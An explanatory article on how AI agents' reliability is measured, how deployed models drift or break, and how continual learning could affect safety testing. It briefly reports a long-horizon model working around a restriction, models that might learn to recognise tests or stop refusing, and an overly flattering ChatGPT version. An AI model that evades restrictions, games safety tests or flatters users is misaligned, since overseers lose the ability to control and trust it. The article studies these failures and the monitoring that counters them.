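| Model | Share of accuracy kept after rewording |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% |
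| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% |

Most of the best models lost little on τ-bench, and the large drops came on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think that τ-bench's airline tasks leave an agent few ways to go wrong, whereas a slight misreading of a GAIA question can lead it to run a different web search. The objection by Hua and colleagues may also apply to GAIA, which accepts only answers that match the reference almost exactly. An agent can find the right fact and still fail if the rewritten question is vague about the answer's format.

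The rewrites were also not always equivalent to the originals. One original question was about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewrite included the names France and Paris, which made the task easier by supplying most of what had to be worked out. Other rewrites may have made the task harder. Sensitivity to wording has probably shrunk in agents without disappearing, but the exact losses are uncertain.

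### Whether reliability keeps up with accuracy

Google's models have improved more in accuracy than in reliability. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an accuracy of 52.5% and a reliability score of 0.78 on GAIA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.2% and 0.82. The newer model failed half as often but closed less than a fifth of the gap to a perfect reliability score. On τ-bench the two improvements were closer in size, with 37% fewer failures and about a quarter of the reliability gap closed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

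Accuracy and reliability are measured on different scales, so "lagging behind" is a loose comparison. Robustness was already above 0.9 for many older models, so it had little room to rise. Consistency is the weakest component of reliability. GPT-5.5's consistency score on Princeton's *Agent* page is 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, where the model was also less accurate. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model can attempt a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

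The study's later figures correct those in its first version, published in February 2026. The original formula gave a task a consistency of zero unless all five runs agreed, which made agents look less consistent than they were. Under the new formula, four successes out of five score 0.36. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test machine or from copies on the web, and blocked access to both.

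### Eight successes in a row

A company that runs an agent unattended needs to know how often it will succeed every time. As with the two assistants that both succeeded 80% of the time, the average alone doesn't settle this. If an agent has an independent 90% chance on every attempt, whatever the task, the chance that it gets the same task right eight times running is

$$0.9^8 \approx 43\%.$$

If the agent always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, the figure is 90%. Real agents usually fall in between. The third agent below always solves 80% of the tasks and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others.

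| Agent, each with 90% average accuracy | One attempt | Three out of three | Eight out of eight | At least one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 73% | 43% | almost 100% |
| Always solves nine-tenths, never the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Always solves four-fifths, 50% chance on the rest | 90% | 82.5% | 80% | almost 100% |

If repeated attempts at the same task are independent, 43% is the lowest possible figure for an agent with this average. The last column ranks the agents differently because it rewards variation. It suits a programmer, who can try eight pieces of code and keep the one that works, but not an airline, which can't take back seven wrong refunds.

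Pan and colleagues recommend publishing how often a system succeeds on all of several attempts. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* does this for 18 models on routine office tasks. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 52% of the tasks in all five runs. It scored only about 60% even under the most generous scoring method, which suggests that most of its failures were persistent rather than bad luck. This is one company's own test, so some caution about the exact numbers is warranted.

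Persistent failures are easier to manage if the agent can predict them. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task how confident it was. Recent models give more realistic figures on average than older ones, but they may still be unable to identify their own mistakes. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is right on average, but its reports don't help a user find the 20% that failed.

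On τ-bench, sorting the tasks by confidence was no better than choosing at random for most models, though it worked somewhat better for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. An airline using one of the other agents would have to check all of its work or accept some wrong refunds. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in these tests, although the newest models broke the rules much less often than the older ones.

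## Reports from deployed systems

If the retailer's assistant starts to make more mistakes, either the customers' requests have changed or the assistant has. The engineers can separate the two if they have kept old conversations. Suppose accuracy was 94% in spring and is 88% in autumn. They put the spring requests to the autumn assistant, and it answers 92% of them correctly. Two of the six lost points therefore come from changes in the assistant, and the other four from the new requests. (They first have to correct the stored answers for any change of policy, or a shorter refund window would look like a fault in the assistant.)

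Outsiders can't see a company's traffic, but they can send a model the same prompts at different times. Public reports are therefore mostly about changes in models and the software around them. Vinay lists unfamiliar inputs among 15 types of failure collected from other papers, but the list doesn't show how often each type occurs.

### Two versions of GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same eight tasks. Both models are now history, but the study is still a good lesson in how to read such comparisons. These are some of GPT-4's results:

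| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that passes its tests exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with any extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answering questions from a US medical exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answering questions by searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The June version of GPT-4 appeared much worse at programming than the March version because it put markers around its code. A chat window would have turned these markers into formatting, but the automatic judge rejected code that contained them. Without the markers, the June code was correct more often than the March code. Format also affected the Wikipedia questions, where the March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the search software couldn't read.

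Many readers took the study's first version as proof that GPT-4 had declined. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Kapoor and Narayanan replied that a model's behaviour can change without any loss of capability. A model gains its capabilities mainly in pre-training, which companies seldom repeat, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows can easily change its behaviour. The study's first version had also tested GPT-4 only on primes. When Kapoor and Narayanan tried 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's March version called nearly all of them prime and its June version called nearly all of them composite. They argued that neither version could really test for primes and that only the model's usual guess had changed.

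Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and the gap in the table remained. The two groups chose their composites differently, which may explain why they disagree. Kapoor and Narayanan left out every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues picked random composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 82% of the composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that checked only those three factors and called everything else prime would score 91% on the revised test. The March version's 84% therefore doesn't prove that it could test for primes, but the June version no longer seemed to make even the easy checks. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four, although the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

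Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their distinction between capability and behaviour is little comfort to a company whose product has stopped working. But the distinction affects how the company can fix it. The company needs another model if the current one has lost a capability, but a new prompt or a line of code that strips the markers may be enough if only the model's behaviour has changed.

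Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers vary by chance. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, whereas running the same version twice changed only 3% to 7%. But OpenAI offered the two versions as separate, dated releases, so the study doesn't show a model changing silently under a fixed name. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT more closely, recording its answers to 21 sets of questions monthly and daily, and according to Chen and colleagues most of the shifts it found were below 5%. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou, one of Chen's coauthors, said it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

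### Answers that a new version breaks

A small change in average accuracy can hide many changed answers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of those changes were corrections, so the share of questions that went from right to wrong must be between 4.2% and 8.2%.

A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a *negative flip*. The average depends only on the balance between these cases and the newly correct ones:

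$$\text{new accuracy} = \text{old accuracy} - \text{newly wrong} + \text{newly right}.$$

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) counted negative flips in families of open models. They fine-tuned the old and new versions of each model in the same way on the same task, as a company would after an upgrade, and compared the answers one by one. The last column of this table is calculated from the other three.

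| Upgrade and test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, school mathematics | 30.02% | 48.18% | 5.88% | 24.04% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, school mathematics | 24.45% | 33.09% | 8.49% | 17.13% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, completing descriptions | 72.74% | 72.91% | 10.27% | 10.44% |

Llama 2 was clearly better at mathematics than Llama 1, yet it failed on about a third of the problems that Llama 1 had solved. In the last row, the average hardly moved, but a seventh of the previously correct answers became wrong. A retailer that compared only the averages could miss this change. Customers and staff learn which tasks they can trust an assistant with, and after such an upgrade some of what they learned is no longer true. Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases where both versions are wrong in different ways, because users may have found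 a way around the old mistake.

Some of these flips may be due to chance rather than the upgrade. Fine-tuning the same model twice with different random seeds would probably change some answers too.

Echterhoff and colleagues reduced negative flips with further training. Where the new model predicted the next token wrongly, they trained it to imitate the old model. Elsewhere, they trained it to match its own predictions from before this training. For the upgrade in the last row, this cut negative flips by about 40% and raised accuracy to 79.53%. It helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and in one such case negative flips rose slightly. The method also requires access to both models' weights, which a company that rents its model doesn't have.

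All of these models are small and date from 2023, so their rates of negative flips don't carry over to current commercial models. In any upgrade, though, the share of newly wrong cases can't exceed the new version's error rate. If a new model gets 98% of the shop's common requests right, the upgrade can have broken at most 2% of them. The limit is higher on harder work. Gemini 3.1 Pro fails almost a quarter of the GAIA tasks, and its predecessor could have solved anywhere from none to all of those. A company can measure the actual rate for its own work by running both versions on the same cases before it switches.

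### Faults in the servers and the product

A model can also give worse answers while its weights stay the same. In August 2025, users began to complain about Anthropic's model Claude. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the company's servers and software. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a compiler that translates code for a particular chip, sometimes removed the most probable next token from the model's choices.

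The misdirected requests began on 5 August, at 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The fault affected far fewer requests to the same model through Amazon, with a peak of 0.18%.

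Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The decline would also have been hard to detect with an accuracy test in the early weeks. Even if every misdirected request had failed, Sonnet 4's accuracy would have dropped by only 0.8 percentage points, and a test of 100 independent requests had a 45% chance of including no misdirected requests. Privacy rules that limit engineers' access to conversations also slowed the investigation.

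Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, gives different causes for a second wave of complaints. The company had changed its products, mainly Claude Code. In March it lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long reasoning made the program appear frozen. Later that month it tried to save computation by deleting a session's old reasoning once, after the session had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices.

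Anthropic made the last change because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote more than its predecessor. It added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, and in one of them both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the instruction. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

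None of these changes affected the API, through which other businesses use the models. A customer monitoring Claude through the API would have found nothing wrong, while people using Claude Code got worse results from the same models. Tests therefore have to run on the complete product that people use. Anthropic's staff had partly failed to do this, because many were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one.

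One user, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ (2026), she found that Claude had shifted from researching code first to editing it first. Anthropic's explanation is consistent with the symptoms but doesn't confirm all of her claims. Session records like these also can't fully separate changes in the product from changes in the work programmers give it, which varies from month to month.

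### Failures in long sessions

Tests can use realistic requests and still be too short to reveal some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not caught, such as working around a restriction where earlier models would have stopped. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, because individual steps could look acceptable on their own. It then restored limited access.

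A long session gives a rare failure more chances to occur. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain mistake at every step, the mistake will appear in 2% of 20-step tests and 86% of 2,000-step sessions. A model's behaviour can also get worse as a session goes on. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and that training them to remember helped. Running many short tests would eventually reveal the rare mistake, but not a decline that appears only in long sessions.

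To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be low severity. The test is better evidence about familiar failures than about new ones, because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to such incidents.

Customers can't work out from either company's reports how often deployed models fail. OpenAI doesn't state how many sessions its model ran. Anthropic gives the share of requests that went to the wrong servers, but not the share that got a worse answer as a result. The companies also choose which failures to disclose, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail. Both of Anthropic's reports followed public complaints, as did OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering version of ChatGPT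 that year. Faults that users don't notice are less likely to become public, so a company that publishes many reports may simply be more open than its competitors.

### When a provider retires a model

A model's retirement is easier to notice than a silent change, because requests to the retired model return an error. In *LLMs for Mortals 6 months later*, Wheeler (2026) describes rerunning all 264 pieces of Python code in his programming book, which call models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon's cloud service. He did this about six months after publication, using the same versions of the Python libraries. The providers had retired three of the models: Claude Opus 4, Claude 3 Haiku and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. After he replaced their names, the rest of the code ran without changes.

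This result is reassuring for half a year, but it has limits. Wheeler kept the old libraries, so he avoided the library changes that caused many models to fail in the tests by Misra and colleagues. He also checked mainly whether the code still worked, and code that runs without an error can return a worse answer than before.

Replacing the model's name was not always enough. The book had used Claude 3 Haiku to show how a cheap, older model compares with a newer one. Anthropic no longer offered anything cheaper than the newer model, so Wheeler had to compare the newer model with a more expensive one instead. He also expects trouble with the temperature setting. He sets it to zero throughout the book so that a model's answers vary as little as possible, but many newer reasoning models don't accept this. For a company, every model retirement forces an upgrade, which can bring negative flips.

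### Detecting a silent change

To catch a change that nobody announces, a customer can keep a fixed set of prompts, send each one several times and store the answers, then do the same again later. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for comparing the two batches. It uses the average similarity $S$ between pairs of answers to the same prompt:

$$D = S_{\text{old, old}} + S_{\text{new, new}} - 2S_{\text{old, new}}.$$

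If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and $D$ is close to zero. Suppose a model used to answer "yes" to a prompt 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, and now gives each answer half the time. Let two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two old answers match 68% of the time. Two new answers match 50% of the time, as do an old and a new answer, so $D = 0.68 + 0.50 - 1.00 = 0.18$. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same character or token.

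Chance alone can produce a $D$ above zero. One can allow for this by shuffling the answers to each prompt between the two batches many times and recalculating $D$ after each shuffle. If hardly any shuffles give a $D$ as large as the original, the model or its settings have probably changed.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected an alteration 77% of the time. The alterations included hidden watermarks and weights stored with less precision, which saves the provider money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The audits compared each service with the original weights and did not measure changes over time, but a customer can do so by using its own stored answers as the reference.

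An alarm from this test doesn't prove a decline, since the size of $D$ explained only about 39% of the variation in how much pairs of services differed in coding accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on companies that resell access to other firms' models, and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave detectably different answers from OpenAI's. It also warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the result applies only to the prompts in the sample.

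More recent methods make constant monitoring affordable. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requests a single token along with the probabilities the model assigned to the possible tokens, where the provider reveals them. Hourly checks of 189 services over more than four months found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. There was no record of the real changes, so the number of false alarms and missed changes is unknown. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two next tokens, because even a slight change to the model can then change which token it favors. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, and the study ran it on 131 services.

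### How many test cases a customer needs

These methods are cheap because they react to any change in the text. Finding out whether the answers have got worse takes many more cases, and someone has to know the right answer to each. If accuracy falls from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of cases needed for each version is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

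The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. For a fall from 90% to 87%, the test needs about 1,770 cases per version.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 200 |
| 85% | about 680 |
| 87% | about 1,770 |
| 89% | about 14,750 |

The number of cases needed grows so quickly because halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples that number. The table makes it less surprising that Anthropic's first tests missed a decline of about 3%.

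The formula assumes that each version is tested on separate cases. Testing both versions on the same cases usually takes fewer, because only answers that change between right and wrong affect the measured difference. If an upgrade breaks 5% of the answers and repairs 2%, about 610 shared cases are enough to detect the same three-point fall. If it breaks 9% and repairs 6%, detecting the fall takes about 1,310, because the additional changes make the measured difference noisier.

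Even with a sample this large, rare requests such as the retailer's early installation questions need their own test set. If the engineers run a weekly test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. After an alarm, they should repeat the test with new answers from the model before they blame the provider or switch models.

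## What researchers expect continual learning to change

The evidence so far mostly concerns models whose weights stay fixed between releases. Many researchers expect a model that kept learning from its work to be far more useful, and some expect it to make today's safety tests unreliable. These expectations are weak evidence, because nobody can check a forecast before its date and several of the forecasters work for companies that sell models. The forecasters also disagree about whether "continual learning" requires changes to the weights or also includes notes and long prompts. Still, researchers could already test many of the forecasters' premises about jobs and models.

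### The case that models must learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his show to do tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. He rated the results five out of ten and couldn't get the models to improve the way his human editors had. A model would pick up his taste after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but lose it when the session ended. He didn't think written instructions could make up for this, and compared them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one failed attempt and writing better notes for the next. Summaries also lose information. Claude Code would often undo an improvement it had worked out with him because its summary left out the reason for it.

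His argument has three empirical premises: experienced workers owe much of their value to what they learned over months in the job, notes and prompts can't pass this knowledge on to a model, and this is the main reason companies don't hand whole jobs to models. His own experience supports the first two for one kind of work, but the third is harder to establish. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that other problems, such as being easily confused, usually held models back in 2025, and that some fine-tuning would probably fix their problems with the podcast tasks. He saw only a difference of degree between models and people in how well they judge their own work and how much they learn from each attempt. If Greenblatt is right about the other obstacles, they should shrink as models improve, and it should become clearer how much learning on the job matters.

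Slow adoption is another possible explanation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that large companies adopt Claude Code months later than start-ups do because of legal, security and budget approvals. Start-ups get the same product, with the same inability to learn, so approvals probably explain much of the delay. Patel objected that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is far more trouble than installing software. Both explanations are consistent with a McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives, cited in Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), in which 80% said AI had made them more productive but only 37% said it had added anything to their company's earnings.

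Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that people learn more robustly than models do, and from far fewer examples. He argued that evolution might explain this for sight and movement, but people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning. This inference is reasonable but not secure, because evolution could have given people general abilities that they reuse for mathematics. He also allowed that human neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make human learning harder to copy. He said he had ideas about the principle that models are missing but would not discuss them.

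Sutskever's complaint and Patel's are separate. An assistant could remember every correction and still need 500 of them to learn what a new employee learns from two, or it could learn from two and forget them overnight.

### What learning in use might bring

Sutskever imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old who is eager but knows little, and who learns to be a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would include a period of trial and error. Patel expects a sudden jump in the value of models, because copies of one model could do different jobs and pool what they learn. He put even odds on AI being able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, chose the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research.

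Pooling what assistants learn is harder when the businesses they work for have different rules. If one shop accepts returns for 14 days and another for 30, their assistants learn different answers to the same question. A pooled model gets both right only if it keeps track of which shop it is working for. Patel himself argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in December 2025 that the first company to succeed at continual learning would not gain a runaway lead. He expected early versions to be partial and rivals to copy them quickly.

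By June 2026, he had turned to the companies' main bet that training on millions of tasks with checkable results will produce models that can learn anything within a session. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that current training needs tasks that have checkable results and that a thousand copies of a model can attempt from the same starting point. Programming allows this, but nobody can rerun an election or the first five years of a business. He acknowledges that it is an open empirical question whether skills learned on repeatable tasks carry over to such work. He also thinks companies waste their most useful data. He estimates that 30% to 50% of their computing goes to serving users, but the models learn nothing from it.

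### The case that it is easier than it looks, or unnecessary

Amodei said in the summer of 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seemed. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought that simply scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

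Amodei gave his reasons in the February interview with Patel. Training on enough data and tasks may make models better than people at most things before they start a job, so they would have less to learn on it. Models also learn from their prompts, which he compared to human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". His main example is programming, where a new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads it into its context and starts work. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it shows that reading can replace months of learning when the material exists. But the example doesn't establish how many other jobs have such material.

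He thought there was a "good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two anyway. He gave roughly even odds that within one to three years a model would match a video editor with six months' experience of the show.

### Six months of work in one prompt

According to the long-context argument, a model doesn't need new weights if its prompt can hold everything an experienced worker has seen. This works only if four conditions hold, each of which has to be tested empirically: the experience exists as text or other recordings, it fits in the context, the model uses it well, and the cost is acceptable.

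Transformer reports that several models accept one to two million tokens. Six months contain about 125 working days, so a record of six months' work would fit only if it averaged no more than about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens per working day, depending on the model.

| Tokens of new material per working day | Total in six months | Days until a million-token context is full |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.25 million | 100 |
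| 30,000 | 3.75 million | 33 |
| 100,000 | 12.5 million | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 125 million | 1 |

The first rows might describe one office worker's reading. The last row is closer to the retailer's assistant, which handles a whole department's conversations and would have to select or summarise them. Video would fill the context even faster.

Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem. A model keeps intermediate results for every token in its context, which take up scarce memory on the chips. If each token needed 100 kilobytes, 3.75 million tokens would need 375 gigabytes for a single user. Patel argues that this store can't keep growing as a model learns from more users, so the learning has to go back into the weights. That is a good objection to pooling everyone's experience in one context, but the retailer's assistant needs only the retailer's experience.

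Using the material well may be the harder condition to meet. Users report that models get worse when the context is very long, and Amodei told Patel that this can happen when companies train a model on short contexts and then offer long ones. Laban and colleagues' tests of piecemeal conversations also showed that earlier material can hinder a model. Newer models may handle stored material better. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes an irrelevant note about apples that Claude ignored but Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up. It predicts that memory files and long contexts will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

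One experiment could distinguish between these views. Researchers would record an editor's first six months in a job, including the drafts and corrections, and then give later work to the editor and to three versions of the same model. One version would get no record, one would get the record in its prompt, and one would be trained further on it.

| Result on the later work | What it would support |
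|---|---|
| With the record in the prompt, the model nearly matches the editor | Long contexts are enough for this job |
| The prompt helps little, but further training closes the gap | Experience has to go into the weights |
| Neither helps much, although the editor improved over the six months | Current models learn too little from each example |
| The model matches the editor without the record | This job needs little learning that the model lacks |

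The answer could easily differ between jobs. A result for programming would say little about the saxophone.

### What had come of the 2026 prediction

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced a feature called "dreaming" for its Claude Managed Agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026), the agents review recent work, look for recurring mistakes and store useful memories for later tasks. Anthropic (2026) says that memory and dreaming turn these agents into "self-learning systems". The agents learn by storing notes, without any change to the model's weights.

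On 27 October, Google Research published a method that does change the weights. The model periodically stops taking requests and moves recent experience into long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that people still set the training rules, and treats the method as research that may or may not reach a product. Smaller companies were already selling something similar for open models. Inc. Russia reported in November that the start-up Trajectory automatically retrains such models on feedback from their users, while people keep control of the process.

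None of these announcements claims that continual learning has been solved. On 2 December, Tech.eu still reported that the reasoning models companies use don't learn continuously and need repeated guidance, like new employees. The article is about a start-up that sells a remedy, and one of the start-up's founders, Mark Girolami, blames the way companies design and deploy these systems more than any basic limit of the models. Meanwhile, OpenAI was withdrawing fine-tuning from its customers.

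Douglas's prediction therefore looks wrong if "solved" means that a leading commercial model learns from its work as a person does. It is arguably right if keeping useful notes between sessions is enough. He didn't specify a test, so we can't conclude much from the prediction. Patel's forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast site has been more accurate. He expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as progress, with human-level learning another five to ten years away. Anthropic's wording came close to fulfilling the first part, which was also the easier part to get right. Amodei's "year or two" runs until early 2028.

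### Safety tests on a model that keeps changing

If a model does learn in use, its safety tests may stop describing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes this argument, which runs as follows:

1. Testers examine one fixed version of a model.
2. Users then get the same version, so the results also describe what users meet.
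3. A model that learns in use changes after the test.
4. This learning can alter the behaviour that the testers measured, because the habit of refusing dangerous requests sits in the same weights as everything else.
5. After enough learning, the results describe a model that nobody uses any more.

The second step is already only roughly true, as Anthropic's server faults and product changes showed. The fourth is empirical, and the conclusion depends on how far and how fast ordinary use shifts the tested behaviour. The initiative describes three ways a programming assistant's behaviour could shift. The assistant could learn about attacks from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons, learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them, or gradually stop refusing requests. Suppose 98 of every 100 people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose. Giving in satisfies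 all 100, including the two who mean harm, so training on user satisfaction would not teach the assistant to keep refusing those two.

*What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, raises a similar concern that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single unchanging base model. The initiative limits its argument to changes in the weights, because people can delete a harmful document but don't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Notes are therefore easier to repair, but a model with a thousand new notes may also behave differently from the one the testers saw, so an old test may no longer be valid.

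Developers could test the model again after it changes. The initiative objects that a model which learns from every interaction also learns from the tests, and may learn to pass them without being safe. Testers could avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off and then deleting the copy. Testing would still require many prompts. To be 95% confident that a model complies with fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests, a tester has to see about 3,000 refusals in a row. If 10,000 customers each had their own weights and every version needed a weekly test, that would take 30 million prompts a week.

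Companies could also limit the updates. The initiative suggests setting a maximum distance from the tested version, retesting a model automatically when it exceeds that distance, and logging what it has learned. But a small change to the weights can have a large effect. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) mentions an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Those edits were deliberate, and ordinary learning may have less effect per changed weight, but the number of changed weights is still a poor safety limit. The initiative prefers to monitor the parts of the model that produce refusals, but admits that nobody yet has mature tools for doing so as a model learns.

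Updating in batches looks more practical. A company collects experience for a week, trains a new version and tests it before releasing it. Google's method has a separate offline phase, which could leave room for such a test. In the preprint covered by The Rio Times, a model edits its own weights, and a person would likewise have to approve every new version. The drawback of batches is that the assistant keeps making the same mistakes until the next release.

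Researchers could measure how serious the problem is by saving a copy of a learning system every month and running the original safety tests on each one. The initiative's concern would be justified if refusals weakened under ordinary use by more than chance would explain and tests between batches repeatedly failed to detect it. Repeated testing would be enough if the copies' results barely changed over many months, or if the tests between batches detected each decline before release.

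## Experiments on learning from a stream of tasks

Patel doubts that notes and prompts can teach a model a job, while Amodei thinks they may teach it much of what it needs. In 2026, several groups began to test this by giving agents a stream of related tasks, such as 40 questions about one database, and measuring whether doing the earlier tasks helped the agents with the later ones.

A system's score may rise over a stream of tasks only because the later tasks are easier. Experimenters therefore also test the system with a reset before every task, and measure the gain as how much higher it scores without the resets. A hard task lowers both scores, so any gain comes from experience or from chance.

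The order of scoring and learning also matters. Suppose the retailer's assistant gets a refund question wrong, receives the correction and then answers the same question correctly. This shows only that it kept the correction. In *score-then-learn* evaluation, the agent's score on a task is fixed before it learns anything from that task. Each task therefore tests what the agent learned from earlier tasks before adding experience it can use on later ones.

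### Measuring the gain

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define the gain on task $t$ as

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with}} - r_t^{\text{without}},$$

where $r_t$ is the system's score on that task with or without its earlier experience. Ten points are a modest gain for a system that starts at 20% and a large one for a system that starts at 85%. They therefore divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

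$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar r^{\text{with}} - \bar r^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{without}}}.$$

In their database test, an agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each question. A wrong answer scores zero. A correct one scores 1 minus the share of the 15 queries used, so a correct answer after three queries scores 0.8. Over 40 questions, Claude Code running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 22.05 points with its experience and 8.20 without. Its normalised gain was

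$$\frac{22.05 - 8.20}{40 - 8.20} = 43.6\%.$$

A gain of 100% would require answering every question correctly without making any queries. No system could do this on the first question, before seeing what the tables contain, so part of the remaining 56.4% was unattainable.

A system can also have a high gain because it does badly without memory, so Asawa and colleagues report a *normalised reward* as well. It uses the same formula but replaces each system's own baseline with the score of GPT-5.4 without memory.

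### Six streams of tasks

Continual Learning Bench has six streams. Each contains something useful that an agent can find out only by working on the tasks.

| Task | Length | What the agent can learn | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping the transmitters on a radio band | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | More transmitters become active |
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 bugs | Where the code is and how to test it | The second project replaces the first |
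| Estimating survival with a fictional disease | 20 datasets | How patients' traits affect survival | Patients, measurements and column names |
| Answering questions about product reviews | 40 questions | What the tables and columns mean | The database's structure and some of its data |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | The opponent's habits | The opponent's style, four times |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | How demand grows by product and city | Which shop's sales are visible |

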